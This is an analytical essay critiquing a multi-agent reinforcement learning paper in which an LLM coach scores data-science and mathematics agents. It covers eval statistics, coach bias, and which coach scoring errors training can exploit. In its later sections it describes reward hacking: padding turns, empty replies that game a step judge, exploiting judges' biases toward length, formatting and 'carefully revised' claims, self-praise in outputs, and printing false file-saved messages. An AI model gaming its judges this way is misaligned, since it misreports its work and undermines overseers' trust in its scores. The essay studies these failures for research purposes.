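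The later decline follows from the same arithmetic. Raw accuracy is 0.889 at both checkpoints, so penalised accuracy drops from 0.719 to 0.670 entirely because two fewer classification attempts succeeded. Penalised F1 drops by a third, partly for that reason and partly because raw F1 also fell.

The raw figures are weak for a different reason. Each checkpoint's average covers only the successful attempts, so it can change because the team succeeded on different tasks. A classifier can also reach high accuracy just by predicting the majority class. The project page describes one that did, with 89% accuracy and an F1 of 23%, and the coach gave it 4 out of 10. The team's average accuracy and F1 at epoch 21 were similar, at 0.889 and 0.263. Averages over several tasks can't prove that the same thing happened here, but the jump in accuracy is poor evidence of better classifiers when F1 hardly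 moved.

### A decline of two attempts

Classification success fell from 9 of 16 to 7 of 16. If both checkpoints had the same underlying success rate, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.72 by Fisher's exact test. For the earlier rise in total successes from 12 to 16, the probability is about 0.38. The evidence for the improvement is therefore only somewhat stronger than the evidence for the later decline, and both changes could be noise.

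Error bars support a similar conclusion, provided they suit such small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula, based on a normal approximation, gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests and can include impossible values. For 7 successes out of 8, it gives a 95% interval from 65% to 110%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 53% to 98%. For classification, the Wilson intervals are 33% to 77% at epoch 11 and 23% to 67% at epoch 21, so they mostly overlap.

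All of these calculations treat the 16 attempts as independent, but they are four attempts at each of four tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the effect for a case in which the success rates of the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $n$ tasks and $K$ attempts at each, the standard error in that case is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K}\right)}$$

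The first term comes from the choice of tasks, and the second from chance variation between attempts at the same task. With four tasks and four attempts at each, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, compared with 12.5 if all 16 attempts were independent. Making more attempts at each task shrinks only the second term. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles repeated attempts by resampling whole tasks, but there is little to resample with only four tasks.

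Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks helps because differences in task difficulty cancel out of the comparison. Miller recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. If no task's underlying success rate had changed, only the luck of individual attempts would remain, and under the same assumption the difference between the checkpoints would have a standard error of about 14 points. The observed fall of 12.5 points is smaller than that, but it could still be real if the team nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at each task. Luck would then play a much smaller part, and two lost successes on a single task could reflect a lasting change. Checking this would require results for each task, which the published totals don't include.

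Li and colleagues also chose epoch 11 because success was highest there among about 40 tests, so some decline afterwards was likely in any case. They do describe classification as declining across their plotted curves after updates 44 to 48, and a trend over many tests is better evidence than two points. But every test used the same four classification tasks and came from the same training run.

Studies of other agents differ widely on how much results change when training is repeated. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a result that ranged from 0.00 to 0.86 when the same training was repeated from five random starting points. In that setting, when one run shows a gain of the size researchers usually publish, the odds that it reflects a real improvement rather than a decline are close to even. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found far steadier training, with average results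 between 20.2% and 21.8% across runs on its main set of tests. It recommends comparing checkpoints by averages with error bars instead of by the best single test. Scores can also vary when the same agent is tested again without retraining. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts at software tasks and concluded that reported gains of 2 to 3 points may be noise, because attempts diverge within the first few per cent of their tokens and then follow different strategies.

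Taken at face value, the final team still succeeds more often than the starting team, 14 times to 12. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, that would count as reward hacking only if epoch 11 were the base policy.

### Whether the coach favoured regression

Li and colleagues' explanation is that the coach favoured regression, the agents exploited this, and classification suffered as a result. They present this as a hypothesis in the paper but as a discovery on the project page, where they call the coach's leaning "a preference we didn't program". Their evidence is the difference between the coach's average scores for regression and classification work. The last two rows of the table are additions to their figures.

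| Regression minus classification | Epoch 0 | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach score, Data Engineer | +1.15 | +1.40 | +1.67 |
| Coach score, Modeler | +0.51 | +1.06 | +1.02 |
| Coach score, Analyst | +1.80 | +1.17 | +0.77 |
| Mean of the three gaps | +1.15 | +1.21 | +1.15 |
| Success rate, in percentage points | +18.8 | +31.3 | +43.8 |

The coach did score regression work higher, for every agent at every checkpoint. That alone doesn't make it biased. Regression attempts already succeeded more often at epoch 0, 62.5% of the time against 43.8%, so an unbiased coach would also have given them higher scores. Suppose the coach gives the Analyst 8 for a successful attempt and 3 for a failed one, whatever the task. The difference in success at epoch 0 would then produce a gap of about 0.9 points, half of the 1.80 that Li and colleagues found. (The difference in success rests on 5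 of 8 against 7 of 16, so it may itself be partly luck.)

On the same assumption, the Analyst's gap should have grown to about 2.2 points by epoch 21, because regression had pulled much further ahead, but it shrank to 0.77. If the coach unfairly favoured regression in the Analyst's work, that bias seems to have faded or even reversed during the period when it was supposed to be causing harm. The Data Engineer's gap did widen, and Li and colleagues point out that this correlates with the specialisation. But the gap would also widen under a fair coach if the Data Engineer was getting relatively better at preparing regression data. Averaged over the three agents, the gap was the same at the end as at the start.

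The prompt may explain some of the preference, because it sets different ceilings on the Analyst's score for classification and regression. A classifier that barely beats chance can earn the Analyst at most 3. For regression, the ceiling depends on RMSE as a share of the range, and even the worst band, above 50%, allows a 4. A regression model that ignores its input and always predicts the average can score higher than that. Its RMSE equals the standard deviation of the quantity. If the values are spread evenly over their range, that is 29% of the range, which allows a score of up to 6. If they follow a bell curve six standard deviations wide, it is 17%, which allows up to 8. So the prompt lets the coach give a useless regression model at least twice the highest score it allows a useless classifier.

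These are only upper limits, so the coach could still have given a useless regression model a low score. The limits apply only to the Analyst, so they cannot directly explain the gaps for the Data Engineer and the Modeler. They might help explain why the Analyst's gap narrowed, since better classifiers would have been subject to the low limits less often.

### Whether the agents exploited it

The agents can't exploit a preference for regression in the most obvious way, by choosing regression tasks. According to the code's documentation, the training program draws tasks in fixed proportions, about 47% classification and 53% regression. Any exploitation would have to come from weight updates that improve the agents' regression work at the expense of their classification work. Batch-wide normalisation gives actions on better-scored tasks higher advantages, but a constant bonus for every action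 on a regression task need not steer training, because the agent gets the same bonus whatever it does on that task.

The timing also fits the hypothesis poorly. The gap existed from the start, but classification improved over the first eleven epochs. On the project page, Li and colleagues suggest that the agents catered to the coach's preference only after performance had peaked. They don't explain why the preference would have had no visible effect before then.

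The published figures contain a more worrying sign in the classification tasks. If the coach scores come from the same 24 attempts as the successes, with two classification attempts for every regression attempt, the average score for each kind of task can be worked out from the two tables. For classification, the mean score over the three agents goes from 4.80 to 5.47 to 5.57, while successes go from 7 to 9 and back to 7. The coach therefore scored the team's work almost 0.8 points higher at the end than at the start, though the team succeeded no more often. Most of the increase comes from the Analyst, whose classification score rises from about 5.0 to 6.9.

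Better predictions in the successful attempts could account for some of this, and so could failed attempts in which the Analyst behaved sensibly. The Analyst may also have learned to write what the coach scores highly without doing better work. To find out, someone would have to compare failed attempts from the start and end of the run and see whether the later ones deserved their higher scores.

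The third premise, that the coach caused classification to suffer, depends on the other two and on a decline that may not have happened. Other causes could produce the same curves. The agents may have overfitted after 21 passes through 64 tasks. Li and colleagues reject simple overfitting because regression kept improving, but regression success stayed at 7 of 8, and the only improvement was lower errors in the successful attempts at two tasks. A team can also overfit on one kind of task sooner than on another. Training hard on regression could also have damaged a small model's classification skills, even under a fair coach.

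### Preferences as a way to steer specialisation

Li and colleagues also suggest that if a coach's preferences shape what agents become good at, developers could choose those preferences deliberately to train specialists. The researchers attribute the unintended imbalance to the coach's lack of access to its past scores. *Agent-as-a-Coach*, a follow-up, gives the coach a memory of those scores.

The idea is reasonable, but it depends on a causal link that remains unproven in this run. The supposed specialisation also brought little benefit. Between epochs 11 and 21, the team completed no more regression attempts than before, its raw RMSE fell from 9.5% to 8.0%, and it completed two fewer classification attempts. A developer who wanted a regression specialist could more simply train the team on more regression tasks. The coach's scores could then still measure quality, whereas a deliberate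 bonus would make them harder to interpret when success and score diverge.

### Data that would decide the matter

To find out whether the coach was biased, researchers need a common scale for the two kinds of task. *DSBench* already has one. For a submission with performance $p$ on a task where a baseline scores $b$ and the best known result is $g$, it calculates

$$\max\left(\frac{p - b}{g - b},\ 0\right)$$

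On this scale, 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means as good as the best known result. The coach could rescore stored attempts with similar values from both kinds of task. If it still rated the regression work higher, it would be favouring regression. For the Data Engineer and the Modeler, researchers could pass each agent's files to fixed, reliable versions of the later agents and apply the same scale to the result.

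New training runs could test whether a bias caused the specialisation. One group of teams would train on the original scores, a second on scores with the average difference between task types removed, and a third on scores with that difference reversed, so that classification got the bonus. If the specialisation disappeared in the second group and switched to classification in the third, the coach's preference would be the cause. If classification declined in all three, something else would be the cause. Each group would need several runs. A fourth group, trained only on the final result, would show how much of the decline is related to coaching.

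The test set is the hardest part to fix because the benchmark has so few modelling tasks. Holding out a different set in each run would let the evaluation cover all of them across runs. Researchers could also test the finished teams on MLE-bench, a separate benchmark with 75 Kaggle competitions according to Bowyer and colleagues, after removing any that overlap with the training tasks.

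## Which errors in a coach's scores training can exploit

Two errors can make a coach equally inaccurate but affect training very differently if one depends on what an agent is given and the other on what the agent chooses. A coach that gives every action on a regression task the same bonus is wrong, but agents earn that bonus whatever they do. If a coach overrates long answers, an agent can earn more by writing more.

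### Errors that depend only on the situation

Let $s$ be the situation, meaning the task and everything else the agent reads before it acts, and let $a$ be its action. Suppose the coach's score is the true quality of the action, $q$, plus a bonus $c$ that depends only on the situation:

$$r(s,a) = q(s,a) + c(s)$$

Training changes the weights in proportion to the score multiplied by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The average effect of the bonus comes from weighting each possible action by its probability:

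$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, c(s) = c(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so giving every action the same bonus cancels out rather than making them all more likely.

Suppose an agent uses method A in 80% of its attempts at a task and method B in 20%, and one adjustable number in the model, the log-odds of A, controls this split. If every attempt gets the same bonus, each attempt with A raises that number by 0.2 times the bonus, and each attempt with B lowers it by 0.8 times the bonus. The average change is therefore (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8) times the bonus, which is zero.

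This result counts against the idea that the data-science agents exploited the coach's preference for regression, or "started favoring regression", as *how to train any multiagent systems end to end from ai*, a forum post about the method, puts it. If the preference was a flat bonus, the agents could gain nothing from it on average. An explanation based on the preference therefore has to show why the bonus did not cancel out.

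### How the cancellation can fail

**Small batches.** The bonus cancels only on average over many attempts. Li and colleagues make two attempts per task, and in the example above both attempts use method A 64% of the time. When that happens, a positive bonus makes A more likely, because there is no attempt with B to offset it.

The size of this effect depends on how many attempts bear on the same habit. Suppose method A is truly better by 0.1, and a bonus of 0.1 is left over after training subtracts the batch mean. The true difference moves the log-odds by 0.016 on average. With two attempts, the bonus adds random movement with a standard deviation of 0.028, which is larger than the movement from the true difference. If all 32 attempts in a data-science batch bear on the same habit, the standard deviation falls to 0.007. This noise slows learning and can make an agent's habits drift, but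 it has no consistent direction, so it does not systematically favour regression.

With clipping, a bonus on every action favours whatever the agent already does most. The clipping limit is proportional to an action's previous probability, so an action at 10% can rise only to 12% before its reward stops counting, while one at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. This matters only if training makes several updates from the same batch, because no probability has moved before the first update.

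**A coach that separates good from bad more sharply on one kind of task** has a more lasting effect. Suppose the score is $k(s)\,q(s,a) + c(s)$, where $k$ is a positive factor that varies with the task. The bonus $c(s)$ still cancels, but $k(s)$ multiplies every update from that task. If the coach scores good regression work six points above bad, but good classification work only two points above bad, regression has three times the influence on the shared weights. That could produce specialists in regression even if both kinds of task received the same average score.

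The table below compares the two ways of normalising scores on four attempts, two at a regression task and two at a classification task. In the flat-bonus case, the two attempts at each task have true qualities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the coach adds 0.2 to the score of each regression attempt.

| Attempt | Score with flat bonus | Advantage, batch-wide | Advantage, per task | Score from uneven coach | Advantage, batch-wide | Advantage, per task |
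|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, better | 0.8 | +1.41 | +1 | 0.8 | +1.34 | +1 |
| Regression, worse | 0.6 | 0 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.34 | −1 |
| Classification, better | 0.6 | 0 | +1 | 0.6 | +0.45 | +1 |
| Classification, worse | 0.4 | −1.41 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.45 | −1 |

With the flat bonus, batch-wide normalisation gives the worse regression attempt the same advantage as the better classification attempt. The gap in advantage between the better and worse attempts is still 1.41 on both tasks, so both give an equally strong training signal. The bonus weakens that signal, though, because without it both gaps would be 2.

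With the uneven coach, the batch-wide gaps are 2.68 for regression and 0.89 for classification. Per-task normalisation makes the two gaps equal again, but with only two attempts per task it has the same weakness as GRPO with a group of two.

The published results don't show whether the data-science coach was uneven in this way, because they include average scores but not the spread within each kind of task. The prompt is weak evidence in the other direction, because its ceilings on the Analyst's score range from 3 to 9 for classification and from 4 to 9 for regression, which leaves slightly more room to separate good classification work from bad.

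**Situations the agent creates.** The derivation treats the situation as given. That is true of an agent's first turn, but the first turn shapes the situation in the second. Suppose a coach gives generous scores to turns that repair errors. If an agent writes broken code and then fixes it, the fix gets a generous score. Because returns include later scores, training also credits the turn that broke the code. Potential-based shaping, which sets bonuses so that they cancel over a whole attempt, avoids this.

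### Why extra turns pay

A flat bonus also stops being harmless when an agent decides how many turns to take. If the coach adds 0.1 to every turn's score on a regression task, an agent that takes three turns collects 0.3 in bonuses and an agent that takes one collects 0.1. Although the bonus per turn depends only on the task, the agent can raise its total by taking more turns.

Li and colleagues' coach rewards extra turns even if every score is accurate. Its scores are never negative, and the method adds them up, so three mediocre turns scored 0.6 each total 1.8, twice the reward for one excellent turn scored 0.9. Splitting that turn's work into three raises the total whenever each of the three scores above 0.3. Only the penalty for drifting away from the original model discourages another turn. At a weight of 0.01, that penalty outweighs a turn scored 1 out of 10 (0.1) only if the divergence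 on that turn exceeds 10.

If these two runs made up a whole batch, the four sums would be 0.9 for the single turn and 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 for the three turns. After normalisation, the excellent single turn has an advantage of −0.51, so training discourages it. The first of the three mediocre turns has an advantage of +1.52 because it left the work unfinished, and its sum therefore includes the scores of the two later turns. The last of the three gets −1.18, but this does not undo the incentive to leave work unfinished. A last turn has no later scores to add, whatever the agent does in it, so that penalty largely depends on the situation and cancels on average.

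As the agent learns to do this, the average score per turn falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but the return that training maximises doubles. A developer who watched only the average would see the coach's scores falling and would not suspect reward hacking. Charts of coach scores therefore need to show the sum as well as the mean.

The agents have some control over how many turns they take. In the mathematics team, the Code Executor can take up to five, and its prompt allows it to "iterate further or output final answers". The data-science agents can also take several. The coach could discourage padding by giving redundant turns very low scores, but it can't penalize them because the lowest possible score is zero.

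How far this incentive extends depends on whose scores are summed, and the paper can be read in two ways. The main text describes the sum as propagating "downstream rewards to earlier actions", and elsewhere the paper uses "downstream" for agents later in the chain. On that reading, the Data Engineer's return would include the scores of up to seven later turns by the Modeler and the Analyst. Seven turns scored 0.6 each would add 4.2 to its return, far more than it could earn by doing one turn well, so it would gain by handing over work that kept the others busy.

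The appendix rules this out by limiting each sum to one agent's own scores. Li and colleagues also propose, as future work, a separate method for passing the final outcome back from one agent to the previous one. The within-agent reading is therefore better supported, and the padding incentive applies to each agent's own turns.

Shifting the scale would reverse the incentive instead of removing it. If the coach's scores ran from −1 to 0, the excellent single turn would return −0.1 and the three mediocre ones a total of −1.2. Agents would then gain by stopping early, even when the task needed more work. The shift matters because agents can choose the number of turns. If that number were fixed, subtracting the same constant from every score would make no difference.

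### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with process rewards. They propose valuing an attempt by its worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest score among $n$ steps, the return at step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

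Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, since they led to it, and later steps get nothing. With this rule, three turns scored 0.6 give the first turn a return of 0.6, less than the 0.9 for a single excellent turn, so padding no longer pays. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight and then adds the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

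Low scores get most of the weight. As the constant $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring step. $T$ is set to 0.1.

They tested the idea on single models that solve mathematics problems. Their judge was a process reward model, a model trained on human labels to score each step of a solution. It can give wrong steps negative scores, unlike a coach that scores from 0 to 10. The main results are for the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with accuracy averaged over five mathematics tests:

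| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | about 30%, after a collapse at update 25 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Known answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores, minimum, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

With the summed version, the model learned to think about problems without solving them, which is a different failure from simple padding. The judge scored steps that set out a plan higher than steps that carried it out. In one solution with three planning steps and six solution steps, summation gave the planning steps advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and every solution step a negative one. Using the minimum instead made every step in that solution less likely, with the largest drop for the first wrong step. Li and colleagues' coach has a similar weakness. It gave 0.8 to a Problem Solver that reasoned well but got stuck.

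With the minimum, reward hacking started later but still occurred. At about update 270, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the same happened in every run that relied on step scores alone. The model had started replying with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or with nothing at all. The judge reads from left to right, so it scored these openings highly without access to the later text, which would have shown that no solution followed.

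Providing known answers for a tenth of the problems made training stable. Average accuracy rose from 49.3% to 53.3%, but almost all of the rise came from one of the five tests, where accuracy went from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four, the averages were 45.4% and 46.0%. The accuracies also come from the best saved checkpoint of each run, so the small differences between the methods may not be real. The gap between the minimum and the sum is far too large to be explained by the choice of checkpoint.

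In the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the trouble with process rewards to noisy step scores, perhaps caused by too few labelled steps. They note that outcome rewards can work better in reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues' experiment supports both explanations. With the same judge, hacking took about ten times longer to appear under the minimum than under the sum, so summation matters, but the judge's own errors caused the later hacking.

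Applying the minimum rule to MAPPA's scores, which are never negative, could reward an agent for doing worse on a later turn. Suppose an agent's first turn scores 0.6. If its second turn scores 0.9, that turn gets a return of 0 because it comes after the worst one. If the second turn scores 0.5, it becomes the worst turn and gets a return of 0.5. Subtracting 1 from every score would fix this, because 0 would then be the best possible return.

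If an agent's overall score is its lowest score on any turn, another turn can only lower the overall score or leave it unchanged. The agent could therefore protect its score by skipping a difficult but necessary check.

The choice of baseline can also reward taking fewer steps. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other attempts from every step, which penalised solutions with more steps. The model learned to put its whole solution into one step, which left no separate steps to score.

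### Length and formatting

An agent can also raise its score within a single turn by adding a feature to its text that the coach overrates. A worse action outscores a better one if the coach's errors favor it by more than the difference in quality, so a small error is enough when adding the feature barely lowers quality.

The best-known error is scoring longer answers higher. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on human preferences pad their answers with repetition and empty phrases. It cites a study in which process reward models gave higher scores to longer steps with the same logic. It also describes reasoning models that produce useless loops of self-correction that look like careful thought. A coach that rewards self-correction could encourage these loops.

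*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges, including the two Gemini 2.5 models that Li and colleagues name as coaches. Each judge compared 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. It also compared pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, lists and bold type). Each figure is the share of cases in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

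| Judge | Preference for longer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The preference for markdown is larger than the preference for length in four of the five judges, and human taste does not fully explain it. In a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the preference but left most of it (0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro).

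The length figures are less certain. With 50 pairs, +0.24 is a margin of only 12 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the longer versions, so the Gemini judges may have preferred them partly for their familiar style. All five judges did recognise completeness, choosing a full answer over a cut-off version of it at least 88% of the time.

Other recent measurements disagree about how much an answer's length biases judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that read both images and text are more vulnerable to wordiness than to the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges (at most 0.010), but warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or scoring instructions.

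Tests with deliberately padded answers are more informative for training than tests with ordinary ones, because a policy trained to raise its score will learn to produce answers that are longer without being better.

### Tone and claims about quality

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a coach's working conditions, because its seven judges scored single answers from 1 to 10. The researchers added cues to the answers without changing their factual content. The table shows the effect on one small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which gave an average score of 5.84 without cues. The changes are averages over nine sets of questions, calculated from the paper's figures.

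| Text added to the answer | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Claim that the answer has been carefully revised | +0.78 |
| A few scholarly terms | +0.17 |
| A few explanatory phrases | +0.16 |
| An academic-style citation | +0.02 |
| Label attributing the answer to GPT-4 | +0.01 |
| Note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful | −0.46 |

Adding a claim that the answer had been carefully revised raised its score by 0.41 to 1.15 points, depending on the questions, though the answer was otherwise unchanged. An agent could learn to add such a claim to everything it writes. A note saying that reviewers were satisfied lowered the score, so a judge does not reward every kind of praise.

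Stronger judges were less affected by the cues. Across the five cues that raised scores, the average gain was 0.24 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.02 for GPT-4.1, so any single cue is unlikely to have had a large effect on GPT-4.1.

There is less evidence that judges reward an authoritative tone than the bias's reputation suggests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists it among known biases and says that judges reward confidence even when the content is wrong. Wang and colleagues name it as a cue that reward models learn from human raters. Xu and colleagues found that scholarly words helped a little and citations hardly at all. Neither is quite the same as confidence, so a coach's developers would do better to test the effect of a confident tone directly.

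Unfavourable cues had much larger effects than favourable ones. A note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered the small judge's score by 1.56 points, and all seven judges gave lower scores in response to negative cues. An agent could therefore gain more by leaving out bad news than by adding praise. If a coach reacts the same way to an admission that a result is untested, training will discourage the admission, and agents further down the chain will miss a useful warning.

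For three of the judges, Xu and colleagues also used a simple calculation on the judge's internal activations to predict whether a negative cue would lower its score. On three sets of questions not used to fit the calculation, it ranked a random pair of cases correctly 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that only read the text. A developer with an open-weight coach could try something similar, but the method would have to predict scores that are too high, because training exploits those.

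### The judge's own style

Judges also tend to favour text like their own. *MM-JudgeBias* observed this when judges scored their own answers alongside those of other models. Soumik reports that *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the bias to be only weakly related to how capable the judge is, so a stronger judge may not solve the problem. The bias is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better.

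Choosing a judge from a different model family, as is usually advised, works for a one-off comparison, where the style of each answer is fixed, but it can give less protection as training changes the agents' style. MAPPA, for example, uses a Gemini model to coach Qwen and DeepSeek models. If text that resembles Gemini's scores higher, each update moves the agents' writing a little closer to Gemini's.

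### Self-praise in training

The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) learned to praise itself during training. It simulates computer environments. For example, it reads a command and predicts what the terminal will display. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and overall quality.

The model began inserting statements such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate. A model can learn to use such terms even if it never sees the instructions, because predictions that happen to contain them score higher. A policy can even imitate the judge's verdict inside its answer.

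The researchers combined the judge's score with the result of an automatic check, in a ratio of nine to one. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one output was possible, so that self-praise earned nothing in those cases, and they removed the model's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction. The paper is good evidence that training can produce self-praise, but it does not report how common self-praise was before or after these changes, so it is weak evidence about which remedy works.

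Agents in MAPPA's data-science team have an obvious opportunity for the same behaviour. The coach treats tool output as evidence of what an agent did, but the agent writes the code that prints it. The Data Engineer's prompt even includes an instruction to print a list of the files it has saved. An agent could print that it saved X_test.pkl without saving it, and the coach might score it as if the file existed. The coach's prompt partly guards against this by referring to a separate list of files saved by previous agents. If the program takes that list directly from the workspace, an agent cannot add a file to it just by printing the name.

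## How every agent can score well while the team fails

A coach can judge every agent's work correctly and still train a team that fails. Each score covers one agent's action, but the team's success depends on how the actions combine. An agent can therefore raise its own score in a way that harms its teammates' work more than it improves its own.

### When an agent's reward is aligned with the team's

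An agent's reward is aligned with the team's result if, with the other agents held fixed, the agent cannot raise its reward in a way that lowers the team's result. The idea comes from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who studied groups of learning programs at NASA. Their paper *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001) gives a slightly stricter version.

The simplest aligned reward gives every agent the team's result. It is hard to learn from, because in a large team most of the variation in the result comes from what the other agents did. Wolpert and Tumer's alternative, now usually called the difference reward, subtracts what the team would have achieved if a default had replaced the agent's contribution:

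$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $G$ is the team's result, $a_i$ is what agent $i$ does, $a_{-i}$ is what the others do, and $c_i$ is the default. Nothing agent $i$ does can change the second term. If the agent switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, its reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the team's result:

$$D_i(a_i') - D_i(a_i) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The difference reward is therefore aligned whatever the default is. The subtraction also removes some of the luck from an agent's reward. If a task is so hard that the team would fail with or without the agent, the agent gets zero, and its teammates' failures don't count against it.

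In a chain of agents, each agent's output depends on what it receives, so holding the others fixed means fixing how they respond to their inputs rather than what they output. To calculate the Data Engineer's difference reward, developers would replace its files with those of a standard cleaning script and run the Modeler and the Analyst again. This takes an extra run for every agent, and chance differences between the two runs add noise. A coach needs less computation because it estimates each agent's contribution from a single run, but its scores are aligned only if it correctly predicts how an action affects the agents downstream.

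### An average that hides the weakest stage

Suppose three agents work in sequence and the team succeeds only if every stage does. Each figure below is the probability that a stage succeeds, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Mean | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.733 | 0.384 |
| After training | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.767 | 0.361 |

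If the coach scores each agent by its stage's success rate, the average score can rise while the team gets worse. The team's success rate is the product of the three stages' rates, so a change at the weakest stage affects it most. In the starting team, one extra percentage point at stage 3, the weakest, raises the team's success rate by 0.64 points, compared with 0.48 points at stage 1 or 2. The average gives all three stages equal weight, so it understates the effect of a loss at stage 3.

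Every agent in a long chain can score well while the team fails most of its tasks. A chain of 24 agents that each succeed 95% of the time completes only about 29% of its tasks.

The table alone doesn't show that any agent's reward is misaligned. If the third agent got worse on its own, its score fell too, and only the average was misleading. But the first agent may have caused the decline, for instance by writing tidier notes that leave out something the third agent needs. Suppose this habit raises the first agent's rate from 0.80 to 0.95 and lowers the third agent's from 0.60 to 0.40, while the second agent's stays at 0.80. The first agent's score rises while the team's success falls from 0.384 to 0.304, so the first agent's reward is misaligned even though the coach measured its stage correctly.

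The difference reward would reveal this. Suppose the default is a standard program that completes stage 1 half the time and writes notes the third agent can use. With that program in the first agent's place, the team succeeds 24% of the time, so the first agent's difference reward falls from 0.144 to 0.064 when it adopts the habit.

If the default is to do nothing, the team always fails without the agent, so the second term is zero and every agent receives the team's full success rate. The reward is still aligned, but it no longer helps show which agent is responsible.

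### Fair blame and lost rescues

Two of the MAPPA coach's scores show how a reasonable judgement of an agent can conflict with the team's interests. The first is the 0.8 it gave the Problem Solver that got stuck without an answer on a problem about counting rectangles in a regular dodecagon. According to the coach, the solver correctly saw that the diagonals of such a rectangle must be diameters of the circle, but wrongly assumed that they must also be perpendicular. When the solver dropped that assumption, the coach said, it also dropped the correct idea about diameters.

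Li and colleagues report another verdict, in which the coach gave 0.6 to a solver that had an excellent strategy for a grid-colouring problem but misunderstood how the squares were connected. Scoring the stuck solver higher may help the team, because an unfinished draft leaves the Code Executor free to compute the answer, while a wrong one can mislead it. But a solver that gets 0.8 for a stuck draft can gain only 0.2 more by finishing. If most scores in the batch are below 0.8, training makes the stuck draft more likely. An agent that learned to reason more impressively but finish less often could raise its score while the team solved fewer problems.

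The second verdict gave 6 out of 10 to an Analyst that couldn't produce predictions because the Data Engineer had not saved a file. This example is an illustration from the project page, *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, rather than a score from the training logs. The three agents scored 3, 8 and 6 in a run that delivered nothing. Their average of 5.7 is close to the team's average coach score of 5.87 at its most successful checkpoint.

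A good argument for sparing the Analyst is that a low score would discourage it from loading the prepared file, which is the right thing to do in most runs. But unfair blame matters less in training than in managing people, because a penalty that depends only on the situation an agent inherits cancels out on average and mostly just makes learning noisier.

The argument against is that a high enough score for blameless failure can remove an agent's reason to rescue the run, even though any chance of success helps a team that has already failed. The Analyst can read the original test data and a summary of how the Data Engineer processed the training data, so it could sometimes rebuild the missing file. The coach gave a 1 to an Analyst that tried to retrain the model itself and wrote code that would crash, so suppose a failed rescue scores 1 and a successful one scores 8. If the chance of success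 is $q$, attempting a rescue scores $1 + 7q$ on average. That is better than a 6 for blameless failure only if $q$ is above 71%. If blameless failure scored 2.5, in line with the guideline in the coach's prompt for crashes caused upstream, attempting a rescue would be better whenever $q$ was above 21%.

The Modeler's score of 8 has the same problem. The Modeler sees a list of the workspace files in its prompt and can take up to five turns, so it could have noticed the missing file and created it. Even the Analyst's 6 is generous, given that its instructions tell it to check the list before loading anything and to report missing files.

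To be fair without discouraging rescues, a coach could give a moderate score for reporting a fault and a higher one for a sensible attempt to repair it, whether or not the attempt succeeds. This is safer when another agent caused the fault, because an agent that gets a higher score for repairing its own mistakes can raise its score by making them.
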